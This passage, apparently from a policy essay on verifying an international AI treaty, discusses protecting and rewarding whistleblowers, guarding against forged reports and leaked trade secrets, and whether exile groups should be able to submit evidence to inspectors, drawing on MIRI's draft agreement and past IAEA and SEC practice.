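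Interviews abroad could help people who were willing to talk but afraid to apply for asylum. In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to take people and their families out of the country for questioning. The inspectors left the following March, apparently without using that right. Under an AI agreement, routine interviews abroad would attract less attention than a single summons. MIRI's draft provides for interviews with researchers but allows their home state to oversee the interviews, which would discourage researchers from accusing that state.

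Rewards for whistleblowers have worked in finance. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed the misuse of customers' money at the investment bank Merrill Lynch received a total of $83 million after a $415 million settlement in 2016. A breach of an AI treaty might produce no fine to share, so member states would have to fund the rewards. MIRI's draft leaves rewards out, and its notes warn that states might see rewards as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

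Money would also attract false reports. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that somebody can independently confirm. Even then, a speculator could report every large warehouse in a city and hope to be right once, so the agency should also require first-hand evidence. Rewards probably matter less than asylum, since no payment would make up for a long prison sentence.

### Planted reports and leaked secrets

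An anonymous channel protects informants but also makes it easier for a rival state to plant a forgery. A forgery could have severe consequences, because MIRI expects penalties to range from sanctions to the destruction of AI infrastructure. States should therefore never impose penalties based on a report alone. An anonymous report could be enough to start an inquiry, but an inspection should require at least one supporting fact from an independent source.

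Forgers could also submit enough plausible fakes to use up the inspection allowance before a genuine report arrived, since MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. A government might plant false claims about itself, let inspectors find nothing and then use the result to discredit real informants. Requiring independent corroboration would limit both tactics, but it would delay the response to some true reports, particularly those about small research groups that leave little outside evidence.

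An honest informant might reveal too much, such as the design of a better training method. Baker and colleagues describe a way to reduce this risk when employees check their employer's declarations. The employee would read the declarations on a computer while representatives of the state and the inspectors were in the room but could not see the screen. The inspectors would learn whether the declarations were true without reading them. Both sides could also agree in advance which questions inspectors may ask, so employees could tell their government if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. This method would not work for a hidden site, which has no declarations to check.

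### Whether exile groups should have standing

MIRI's draft protects individuals, including anyone with important information about a breach. It would cover an exile group's informant but give the group itself no formal role. The IAEA's method doesn't require one either, since the groups' public statements already reach analysts as open-source information. A formal role could still give a group a private route to inspectors and a right to some response.

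The main argument for giving exile groups standing is that they can reach people who would never contact an international office. They may also have leads that governments lack, as the MEK perhaps did with Kalaye Electric. A group with no official route has to hold a press conference to be heard, which warns the accused government. With regular contact, inspectors could question the group about each claim and record how often it was right.

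But any contact with such a group would help the accused state portray an inspection as part of a hostile campaign. Some governments would not want to fund an agency that dealt with a listed terrorist organisation, as the MEK was in 2002. A foreign intelligence service could also pass information through the group. If standing included a right to demand inspections, a group that wanted to overthrow a government could use inspections to harass it.

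These objections are strong against a right to demand inspections but much weaker against a right to submit information. The compliance committee of the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, already accepts complaints about states from members of the public, including campaign groups. An AI agency could give exile groups a similar right to submit evidence and receive a reply, while its member states would decide whether to inspect.

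In return, a group should have to tell the agency in confidence whether another party supplied the information. It should also have to keep the claim private for a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, while inspectors try to gain entry. It could publish after that, which would give the agency a reason to hurry. A group that broke these rules could still submit reports, but the agency would no longer have to reply.
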